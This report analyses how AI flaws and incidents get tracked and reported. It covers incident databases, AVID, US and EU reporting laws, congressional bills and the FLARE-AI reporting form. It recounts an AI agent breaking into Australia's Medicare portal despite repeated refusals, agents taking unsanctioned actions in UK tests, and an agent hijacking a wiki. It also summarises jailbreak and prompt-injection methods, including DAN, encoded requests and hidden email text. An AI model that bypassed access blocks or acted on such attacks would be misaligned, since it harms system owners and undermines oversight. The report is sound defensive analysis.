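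The email went to an address for tips about security bugs, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff then took until 15 September to confirm that the portal was vulnerable. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when the government revealed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Three other government systems might also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

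The event involved two flaws. One was an ordinary bug in the portal, which an AI system happened to find. The other was in the model's behaviour, because the agent kept looking for a way in after repeated refusals. OpenAI's email was addressed to an inbox for bug reports and described a "security vulnerability", so Services Australia's security staff began checking and protecting the portal. Fixing the portal would not make the agent less likely to break into another one.

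The breach is incident 1707 in the AI Incident Database. The database's page *Government of Australia*, which lists incidents that affected the government, shows that editors had attached six reports to it. The entry is dated 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States. A count of incidents by date now places this one in June, although the public could not have found it in the database until late September. Counts for recent months will therefore tend to be too low.

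The documents released in parliament in November belong in the same entry under the database's rules. But the OECD's monitor would probably treat news coverage of those documents as a new event, because it came about two months after the first stories, well outside the four-day limit.

### Could an engineer identify the model and the flaw?

An engineer who read the database's summary of the Medicare breach could identify the company but not the model. The only implicated system tagged is "AI agent systems", a general category. According to the summary, the agent got past repeated access blocks while doing research. The summary does not include the model version, the agent's instructions or the tools it had.

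The editors can't do much about this. Atherton and McGregor ask for the name of the product or model when it is known, and forbid guessing. Incident 1633 has much more detail because the UK's AI Security Institute published a technical report about its own tests. During these tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The entry names both models, attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, and links to the report. An engineer at Anthropic could start investigating from this entry, although the name "Mythos 5" may cover more than one version.

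*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators looking for the cause of an incident get logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. For the Medicare breach, logs might show whether the agent recognised the blocks as a refusal or treated them as a technical fault. The two explanations would call for different training. OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence", which may include such logs, but other developers can't learn from evidence that isn't shared with them.

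The OECD plans to accept incident reports directly through a common form, which might help. It started with 88 possible criteria for describing an incident and reduced them to 29, only seven of which are mandatory. A short form makes people more likely to report, but it also makes it easier to leave out the technical details.

### Flaws before they cause harm

A tracker can record an incident without reproducing the flaw behind it. The agent broke into the Medicare portal once, and that is enough for an entry. But the entry can't show how often the agent would do so again, or whether OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

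Frequent flaws are also easier to manage when each entry covers an event. The database recorded the 19 actions in the UK tests as one incident, even though they involved two companies' models. The 8,648 successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition would probably have produced no incidents, because the guide normally excludes harmless demonstrations and failures that stay within testing. At most, an editor could file the paper about the competition as an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

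The two jailbreaks that CERT/CC published in 2025 would normally count as issues too, and so would EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. An attempted attack on a real target can count as near harm if something outside the system stops it, but usually not if the product's own filter does. A model could therefore have a serious weakness that the database wouldn't record as an incident until the filter failed.

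The OECD's monitor is less consistent, which occasionally makes it more useful for early warning. In September 2025 it listed a flaw that the security company Radware had found in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email could make the agent send private Gmail data to an attacker. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) calls the flaw an incident, although nobody had confirmed that anyone exploited it. By the OECD's definitions it looks more like a hazard. Still, the flaw got a public entry, whereas a similar one would probably get no CVE identifier under OpenAI's later policy.

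Neither tracker handles flaws that transfer from one AI system to another well. The AI Incident Database can group a new event with an old one as a "variant", but only if the same system was involved and the causes and harms were similar. If criminals used one jailbreak on chatbots from five companies, the five events would not qualify as variants. An editor could link them as related incidents, but that link does not mean they share a cause.

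Automatic suggestions are not yet a substitute for an editor's judgment. For the UK tests, the database's text-matching software suggested three poor matches: a 2011 case about defamation through autocomplete, a facial recognition trial at the Notting Hill Carnival, and a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant. An editor had picked a much better match, in which a Meta model exploited a real company's service during a security test.

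The trackers' published procedures also do not include warning other developers. A company that builds agents could read about the Medicare breach and decide to test its own models for the same behaviour, but it would have to design the test itself because the entry does not include the agent's instructions.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI also publishes cases of its agents misbehaving. It had published 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anyone can read these disclosures, which is an advantage over confidential reports to a regulator, and they can include events that harmed nobody. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, when, and how much to explain, so 19 is a poor measure of how often its agents misbehave. A company that looked harder for misbehavior and published more cases would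 appear worse than one that published little.

OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them not to discuss it. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. It called the event a case of misalignment, similar to others it had disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour.

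OpenAI has a point about standards, because coordinated disclosure doesn't fit this situation well. When a company's agent breaks into somebody else's computer, the company is the finder, the supplier of the agent and the cause of the breach. But it doesn't need an industry standard to tell the computer's owner promptly. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the owner after its security team documented the Medicare breach.

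### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that make some reports compulsory. These laws set much higher thresholds for reporting than the AI Incident Database does.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; imminent dangers go to a suitable authority | A yearly summary from 2027, without names |
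| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by the office |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports |
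| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The same | Generally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident happened | No routine publication of reports |

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers deception by a model only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

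The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable in California, because it injured nobody and the agent bypassed an Australian agency's controls, not OpenAI's. An agent that tricked OpenAI's staff into switching off their own monitoring would be much closer to a reportable case, although lawyers could still argue about whether it had increased catastrophic risk.

New York's shorter deadline would not change this result, because the state's definition closely follows California's. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Jailbreaks would rarely count under either law, because getting a model to give dangerous instructions is not in itself one of the listed events.

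The EU AI Act's list of harms is close to the one in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), but the Act adds "serious" to most of them. The Act's duty for general-purpose models applies only to those that pose what it calls systemic risk. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the EU postponed its main rules for most of these systems until then. It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028.

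A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets more precise deadlines for general-purpose models. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. If the agent had broken into a French health portal and the AI Office considered the breach serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, five days after its security team documented it. The report would have gone to regulators, and the code would not have required OpenAI to tell rival developers. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act don't go directly to the public either.

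California's first yearly summary is due in 2027. The law requires the state to combine the reports and remove names, so other developers may learn how many incidents there were, but not which models were involved or how to test their own models for the same flaws.

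## Proposals for a public registry of AI flaws

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already assigns public ID numbers to flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks and biases that rarely get a CVE identifier. It belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, and relies on volunteers. Since 2024, members of Congress have introduced three bills that would have NIST, a federal agency, track such flaws.

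### How AVID works

AVID's *Database* describes two kinds of record. A report, such as AVID-2026-R0645, covers "one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence", for example a test that a model failed. A vulnerability is a recurring failure that several reports may support. One example is AVID-2023-V009, the flaw in Proofpoint's email filter that also has a CVE identifier. The year in an identifier is when AVID added the record, so a 2026 number can belong to a flaw reported in 2024.

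Reports come in four types, depending on the evidence. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, and an "advisory" is based on several incidents. A "measurement" includes data and a metric, and it becomes a "detection" if the result crosses a critical threshold or a statistical test confirms it.

AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines an AI vulnerability broadly enough to include biased data and models whose output changes too much when their input changes slightly. Some early records stretch even that definition. They list as vulnerabilities a security robot that fell into a fountain and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. Both would count as incidents in the AI Incident Database.

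The classification scheme in AVID's *Taxonomy Library* sorts flaws by their effects for auditors and by the stage of the system's life for developers. Effects fall under security, ethics or performance. For example, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. AVID files this under one security code (poisoning of the data a system takes in), two ethics codes (group fairness and toxicity) and the deployment stage. Since its relaunch in 2026, AVID has also let organisations sort its records by other schemes, including CVSS scores.

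According to AVID's *Community*, anyone can fill in a form for AVID's team to review or propose a record directly on GitHub. Software now does much of the writing. A program turns the results of garak, an open-source scanner for language models, into AVID reports, according to garak's *Reporting hits*. AVID also has an AI agent that reads a web page and drafts a report from it. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that almost all the early submitters had found the long form a chore.

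### One entry, field by field

AVID's report R0645 (2026) records a garak test of rnj-1-instruct, a model from Essential AI. The description names the model and the "probe", garak's term for a set of test prompts. This probe uses DAN ("do anything now"), a well-known jailbreak that tells a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. The details field wrongly describes DAN as a model, which a reviewer who knew the jailbreak should have caught.

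The metrics field has two results for 127 tries. One automatic detector found that the model passed none of them, and the other found that it passed 45, or 35.4%. The attack's success rate was therefore either 100% or about 65%, depending on the detector. The entry doesn't make clear what each detector looks for, or whether garak sent one prompt 127 times or many prompts once each. The word "ablation" in the probe's name suggests that garak sent variants with parts of the prompt removed. If so, the figures describe a family of prompts and not how reliably any one of them works.

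The next fields name Essential AI as the developer and Together AI, a hosting company, as the deployer. Naming the deployer is useful because the same model may behave differently on another company's servers. But the entry has no code or dated name identifying which copy of the model Together AI was running. It classifies the flaw as a security issue, of the type "adversarial example", at the evaluation stage. The last fields give the report type (measurement) and the date, 17 March 2026. The credits field is empty.

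The entry does not show whether anybody notified Essential AI, whether the company changed the model, or whether the same prompts worked on other models. AVID has results for other models on this probe in separate reports.

### Where AVID's growth comes from

AVID's first release had 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. It had only 33 reports by the end of 2025, then added about 700 by 17 March 2026. By May the numbering had reached at least 1,537. Sorting the 2026 reports up to 17 March by title gives roughly this breakdown:

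| Kind of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| garak scans of six models | 511 | 72% |
| Copies of CVE records | 93 | 13% |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, mostly from the bug bounty programme 0DIN | 66 | 9% |
| Other | 37 | 5% |

The growth therefore mostly reflects how many scans people ran and is not evidence that models became less safe in 2026. A volunteer could add another 88 reports in a day by scanning a seventh model.

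Nobody seems to have checked some of the copied records closely. One is about a flaw in Microsoft accounts, and its title doesn't mention AI. Two others, both about the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, have the same title but different CVE numbers. They could be two similar bugs or a copying mistake.

AVID has paused creating vulnerability records. Majumdar says this is because people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The pause is understandable, but it means AVID is collecting evidence without deciding which reports describe the same flaw.

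### Three bills in Congress

In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required NIST to update the NVD and develop ways to manage AI security vulnerabilities, according to BillTrack50's summary (2024). The senators argued that existing databases do not reflect how AI systems "can differ dramatically from traditional software", as Duo's *Proposed Bill Would Create Reporting Database for AI Security Incidents* reported. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and died there when that Congress ended in January 2025.

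The NVD had almost stopped enriching ordinary bugs three months before the senators asked it to cover AI flaws. In a statement released by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2024), Christopher Padilla of IBM urged Congress to fund the existing systems adequately.

Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced a similar House bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 9720* (2024), that September. A version published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) would have required NIST to identify AI vulnerabilities that the NVD does not suit and to develop other procedures for them. This was a sensible start, but the bill authorised no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 9720 Introduced* (2024). The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 25 September (CyberScoop, 2024), five days before NIST missed its own deadline for clearing the backlog. AIP's *AI Incident Reporting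 and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no later action on the bill.

Ross tried again in 2026, introducing the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act with Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill in June and sent it to the full House. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Ross's office, describes the bill as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, but the committee's text does not limit reporting to developers.

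The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw in nearly the same words as Longpre and colleagues, and adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or harm. Jailbreaks and biases would clearly qualify. NIST would have to set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and could ask a university or research institution to run it. NIST would also bring together companies, researchers and others to define nine terms, from "vulnerabilities" to "catastrophes", and to agree on when people should publish a flaw.

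The bill leaves most of the hard decisions to those meetings. It does not specify how to count flaws or name a model. Reporting would be voluntary. The bill authorises no money and sets no deadline for the database. NIST's only deadline is to report to Congress within three years of the bill becoming law.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to circulate warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banks and hospitals already have centres of this kind, which mainly serve their members. Such a centre could warn a power company about a new prompt injection within hours, but a small firm outside the group might not be warned, and researchers would still lack a public name for the flaw. The plan gave no budget or deadline for the centre.

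### What an entry for a jailbreak would need

A useful entry would need to let a developer find the affected model, a tester repeat the attack, and a customer see whether anything had changed. The entry below is an invented example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Gives instructions for making an illegal drug |
| Technique, in public | Disguises the request as a different kind of task |
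| Model A, hosted, version of 3 August | 31 of 50 tries succeeded |
| Model B, open-weight, identified by a code computed from the file | 7 of 50 |
| Model C, hosted, version of 12 September | 0 of 50 |
| Test conditions | 5 October, default settings, a person read every answer |
| Status of model A | Filter added on 20 October; 0 of 149 tries succeeded on 22 October |
| Status of model B | Downloaded copies unchanged; advice available for makers of applications |
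| Status of model C | Not reproduced |
| Withheld from the public | Exact prompts and the models' answers |

The number of tries matters as much as the success rate. Seven successes in 50 tries is 14%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 26%. For model C, 50 failures show only that the rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. "Not reproduced" is therefore more accurate than "not affected", the status that CERT/CC gave DeepSeek. The 149 failures on model A lower that limit to 2%, but only for these prompts and while the filter stays in place.

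The dates let a reader see when a result is no longer current. If model A's developer releases a new version in November, the entry should show that nobody has tested that version yet.

Customers would also need to know which model is inside the products they use. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes pairing an AI vulnerability database with an "AI bill of materials", a structured description of a model. If suppliers published one for each product, a company could look up model B and find every tool that uses it, much as companies can now look up products that contain curl. Suppliers that don't want to reveal which model they use would probably resist.

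Deciding what to withhold is difficult because a description can give away the attack. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Educational Research Document" Tactic* gives the public a short summary and the names of the models, and reserves the full prompts and variants for paying customers. But the title alone gives readers a good idea of what to try. The attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt without the original code worked about two thirds of the time, so withholding prompts would more likely slow a capable attacker than stop one. A public registry could give the prompts to affected developers and vetted testers for free, and use vaguer titles for the most dangerous attacks.

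This entry took 299 tries. A program can run them quickly, but a person who spent a minute on each answer would need five hours, while an NVD analyst needs roughly an hour to enrich a software bug. A registry could not spend five hours on every rephrased prompt.

### Grouping by technique

AVID's 511 garak reports could be grouped into far fewer entries. They come from running the same 88 probes on six models, with a separate report for almost every combination. Giving each probe one entry, with a row for each model, would reduce them to 88 entries. Many of the probes are also similar. Fifteen of them hide a request in a code, such as Morse or Base64, and differ only in which code they use. Grouping the probes by garak's own families would leave 24 entries.

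AVID already covers several models in one report for some jailbreaks. Report R0061 (AVID, 2026) gives scores for seven models from five developers, which would have taken seven reports in the garak format. However, R0061 does not give the number of tries, so readers cannot tell how much a difference between two scores means.

Grouping reduces the number of entries but not the amount of testing, and it takes judgment. Going by their titles, at least four of the 0DIN jailbreaks wrap the request in a story, and careful editors might well disagree about whether that makes them one technique.

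Companies may dislike sharing an entry with competitors, since the flaw stays listed as open until the slowest company acts. Giving each model its own status within the entry solves most of this problem. The developer of model A can then show that it added a filter, even if model B never changes.

### Should the registry be separate?

A registry outside the CVE Program could list a jailbreak without first resolving NVIDIA's objection that models should rarely have CVEs. AVID is one such registry, and more than 80% of its 2026 reports up to mid-March concern model behavior, whereas such flaws are rare on the CVE List.

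A separate registry can also have fields that suit models. The entry for rnj-1-instruct gives the number of tries, which a CVE record does not require, and lists the developer and the host separately. But AVID has also faced the argument over definitions, and it responded by no longer naming vulnerabilities. Similar questions stalled the CVE working group's playbook.

The argument from expertise is only partly convincing. AVID's volunteers include people who know machine learning well, and they have built tools that NIST lacks. But the entry that wrongly lists a famous jailbreak as a model suggests that they don't have time to read everything. In the eleven weeks from mid-March to the end of May, AVID added at least 828 reports. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one full-time analyst almost 21 weeks.

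The main drawback of separation is that it spreads information across more places. MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database* describes another registry for public models, where users can vote for reports, and ModelOriented's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* describes a third. A developer looking for every published flaw in an open-weight model would have to search all three registries, plus CERT/CC's notes.

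AVID also assigns its own numbers to bugs that already have CVE numbers. Report R1537, from AVID (2026), copies the CVE record for a flaw in CVAT, an image-labelling tool, because such tools help produce training data. The supplier had fixed the bug in 2024. The report includes the CVE number in its description, so readers are unlikely to confuse the two records, but most of its content was already public. AVID's documentation describes the database as a bridge between the NVD and other collections, and a link to the CVE record would have served that purpose with less work.

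A public registry of AI flaws risks creating a second backlog, and in a sense AVID already has one. It publishes reports promptly, but more than 1,500 of them still need to be sorted into related groups.

The danger of publishing a list of working attacks is a weaker objection to AVID, since anyone can download garak and run its probes. Attackers can use AVID's scores to see which models are weak against which probes, but customers can use them the same way. New jailbreaks need more care, and a government registry with vetted access might handle them better than either full publication or 0DIN's paid service.

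It would probably be best to leave flaws in AI products to the CVE Program and have a separate registry cover only flaws in model behaviour, grouped by technique. Testing models for these flaws would require few staff. Trying 88 techniques 50 times each on a new model produces 4,400 answers, which one person could read in about two weeks at a minute each. Four people could therefore cover about 100 model versions a year, compared with the NVD's 21 analysts. The registry would also need staff to sort new reports and deal with developers.

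So far, nobody has offered to pay for even a small team to run a registry. Neither House bill authorised new money, and NIST could not take on the work without neglecting ordinary bugs further. 0DIN funds itself partly by selling the details that a public registry would need to share. The 2026 bill would let NIST hand the database to a university or research institution, but that institution would also have to find the money.

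## FLARE-AI, a form that sends one flaw report to many recipients

A registry can list only the flaws that somebody reports, and many companies that sell AI products have no public address for such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. The vendors ranged from makers of large models to sellers of data-analysis platforms. For 96 of them (36%), they found no bug bounty, no disclosure policy and no email address for security reports. They may have missed a few of these channels, but they checked several sources for each company, so someone trying to report a jailbreak would probably have missed them too.

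### Which flaws vendors accept

Of the 264 vendors, 40% pay for valid reports, 16% accept them without paying, and another 21 (8%) give only a contact address. Only 48 (18%) mention AI risks anywhere in their policies. Companies that make models do better than the rest. About half mention AI flaws, and only 8% have no channel for reports.

The table shows how often the policies mention certain types of flaw and how often they accept reports of them.

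| Type of flaw | Mentions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying a model by querying it | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Invented facts ("hallucination") | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the mentions, not of all 264 vendors, and there are few mentions. If two more vendors had accepted jailbreaks, the share would have been 45%. Vendors that don't mention AI may also accept some of these reports, but a researcher can't know that in advance. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection, although its policy doesn't mention AI.

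Piao and colleagues found that vendors' policies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors wanted a clearer effect on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that such flaws are hard to reproduce, and two that they are hard to patch. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That makes sense for a security team whose job is to protect customers from each other, but a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon puts people outside the session at risk.

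Researchers also have to consider whether a company might take legal action against them. Of the 48 policies that mention AI, 67% include some protection for people who test in good faith, compared with 18% of the other policies.

Eight vendors don't treat AI flaws as security vulnerabilities and send reporters to another channel, which pays nothing. Such channels can be very limited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's chatbot, which let a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe". They got no acknowledgement and could not describe the method that produced the answer. A developer who sees only one bad answer may block that answer and leave the jailbreak working.

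### Twelve forms and five problems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security agencies and public databases. Only 3 accept anonymous reports. The shortest form, which OpenAI uses for security bugs, has 7 fields, while MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems has 53.

Eight of the 12, including the forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

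They describe five problems with the present arrangements. Reporting channels are hard to find, and many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them. The organisations disagree about which flaws count and sort them into different categories. Their forms collect different information and often leave out details that a developer needs, such as the model's version. Reports rarely reach everyone affected. Finally, only one of the 12 forms, the AI Incident Database's, has guidance for cases in which the evidence is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children.

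Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, the largest group, and nine worked for AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, because a long one puts people off, but recipients wanted much more detail because they have to work out what went wrong.

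### Filling in the form

FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups by hiding questions that do not apply. A reporter begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve sexual abuse material showing children, whether real or synthetic?

If a reporter answers "yes" to the question about abuse material, the submission ends and the website directs them to the proper authorities. The form sorts all other reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, based on the answers about harm and bad intentions. Most jailbreaks that researchers find would be vulnerabilities, because somebody could misuse them but nobody is known to have done so.

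The reporter then fills in six required fields, which Longpre and colleagues treat as the core of a report: the affected system, the kind of flaw, a description, the impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name.

Further questions depend on the earlier answers, and the form has up to about 30 fields in all. For example, the reporter sees questions about an attacker's aims and resources only if somebody could misuse the flaw. The form has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society, because a chatbot that flatters its users may do little damage to each of them but a lot across millions.

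The website turns the answers into a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that a program can process it. The reporter can download the file without sending it, or choose who should receive it. The website preselects developers, coordinators and databases that match the report, and the reporter can change the selection. The system is designed to send the report by email or directly into the recipients' software, and to convert it into the formats that CERT/CC, AVID and others use. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

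A complete report can still be confusing. Longpre and colleagues include an example report about an attack that recovered part of OpenAI's models by sending them many queries. The only affected system listed in the report is GPT-3.5-Turbo, with no release date, but according to the description, the researcher extracted data from two other models, ada and babbage. The report is also labeled "Real-World Incidents", although the researcher found the flaw by testing. An engineer would have to read the description carefully to know which models to check.

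### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI help break into a company's network. The jailbreak works in 12 of 20 tries on one chatbot, 5 of 20 on another and 1 of 20 on the third. The researcher wants to tell all three companies and CERT/CC.

| Form | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security flaws | 5 | 9–20 |
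| Google, AI bug bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

The four separate forms have 32 to 36 required fields in total, while FLARE-AI has six. With so few recipients, the researcher might save an hour at most, since they can copy much of the text from one form to the next. The saving grows with the number of recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With FLARE-AI, the researcher also doesn't need to know that CERT/CC exists or which of OpenAI's forms to use.

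The researcher answers "no" to the question about past harm and "yes" to the one about bad intentions, then selects the three chatbots. The published example suggests that a report can list several systems but has only one rating for severity and one for how common the flaw is. The researcher would therefore have to put the three success rates in the description or the reproduction instructions, where a program could not easily compare them.

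Each report has its own number, so recipients can tell that they have the same report. CERT/CC could ask Google about it by number, which would not be possible if the researcher had filled in four unrelated forms. But the number identifies the report, not the jailbreak, so if another researcher reported the same jailbreak, that report would get a different number.

After delivery, the companies act separately. One might block the prompt, and another might reject the report because its policy excludes jailbreaks. The company whose chatbot the jailbreak worked on once in 20 tries might test the prompt ten times, fail to reproduce the flaw and close the case. If the true success rate is one in 20, there is about a 60% chance that the jailbreak won't work in any of the ten tests (0.95¹⁰).

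The researcher can state a plan to publish, for example within 30 days. This warns the recipients, but none of them has agreed to the date. CERT/CC could negotiate a date with them if it took the case. Its reporting platform, VINCE, is one of the channels FLARE-AI connects to, and Carnegie Mellon University says staff will arrange disclosure with the affected companies "if warranted". The form can alert the companies to the jailbreak, but CERT/CC staff would still have to get them to work together.

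### Who else is affected?

FLARE-AI is most useful for flaws that transfer between models, because one report can reach several companies that would not tell each other. The reporter still has to find out, or guess, which models are affected. During the consultation, researchers were unsure whether to select each affected model or say that the flaw was common across providers. The published list of major design changes includes no fix for this.

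A reporter who has tested three chatbots could also send the report to ten other developers as a precaution. That might be sensible for a jailbreak that has worked on every model tried. But most attacks transfer less reliably, so some of those developers would spend time looking for a weakness their models don't have.

Companies that build on someone else's model are harder to include, because they will get a report only if the reporter or a coordinator knows about them. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model.

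Some researchers can already reach several companies without the form. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) describes a trick that the security company LayerX found in AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. An attacker could get the browser to try to hack a website by persuading the model that it was playing a game. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem. A student or an ordinary user has fewer contacts than a security company and would probably gain more from FLARE-AI.

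### Cheaper reports and the people who read them

Making reports easier to send does not give recipients more time to read them. If a report takes ten minutes to read, sending it to a dozen organisations takes up two hours of their time in total. When reporting to that many organisations took a day, few people did it without a good reason. If it takes a quarter of an hour, more people will report flaws, both important and trivial.

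Security researchers raised a version of this problem during the consultation, warning that near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompt or the answer, could flood the system. They suggested using software to detect reports with similar meanings. Longpre and colleagues record the suggestion but do not list it among their major changes.

Duplicate detection would be hard to add to FLARE-AI without changing its design. Software has to compare a new report with old ones to spot a duplicate, but FLARE-AI does not keep old reports in one place, so each recipient would have to do the comparison. For example, the simulation template in the Gray Swan contest produced 63 successful attacks. If its finder had reported each attack separately to four organisations, they would have received 252 reports in total, and each organisation would have had to work out that its 63 described much the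 same trick.

FLARE-AI could store a short fingerprint of each report, which would be less useful to a thief than the full text. But an exact fingerprint would fail to match a reworded prompt, and one that captured the meaning might reveal something about the attack. I expect the large databases and coordinators would be better places to match reports, since they have to store them anyway.

Better-organised reports may save some time. A recipient's software could use the labelled fields to send privacy leaks to one team and jailbreaks to another, or to put reports that don't explain how to reproduce the flaw in a slower queue. Sorting reports this way might have helped CERT/CC's 2025 messages reach the right teams.

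Extra reports might outweigh these savings. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work. Their user sessions showed what confused people about the form, such as the lack of an "unknown" option, but did not show whether developers fixed flaws sooner.

FLARE-AI also does not rank reports. Reporters choose the severity themselves, and some will exaggerate it to get attention. A shared standard would make their ratings easier to compare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the standard that Anthropic has published with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. That standard does not cover other dangers, such as chemical weapons, and somebody would still have to check that reporters had applied it properly.

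### Flaws that come and go

For a flaw that is hard to reproduce, the most helpful optional field is probably the session identifier, a code for a particular conversation. If the company keeps logs, its engineers can use the code to find that conversation, even if the model never gives the same answer again. They may also be able to see which version was running. Several developers wanted something easier than typing in a code, such as an automatically generated link.

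A session identifier is useful only to the company that hosts the model. CERT/CC could not use it to search OpenAI's logs, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have no such record. In those cases, recipients have to rely on the reporter's description of the test.

The numbers of tries and successes are also optional. A researcher who reports a jailbreak could easily provide them, and "5 of 20 tries succeeded" would help the recipient decide how many tests to run. Requiring them would not suit every report, since a person whose chatbot leaked private information has often seen it happen only once. FLARE-AI already shows extra questions depending on earlier answers, so its developers could require these numbers only for jailbreaks.

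Anonymity makes this harder. It protects people who fear retaliation, but if an anonymous report leaves out a setting that affects the result, the recipient can't ask the reporter about it.

### Misuse and false reports

A collection of working attacks would be valuable to criminals. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of theft by having no central store, though every recipient still has to protect its own copy. It is also meant to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only information suitable for the public.

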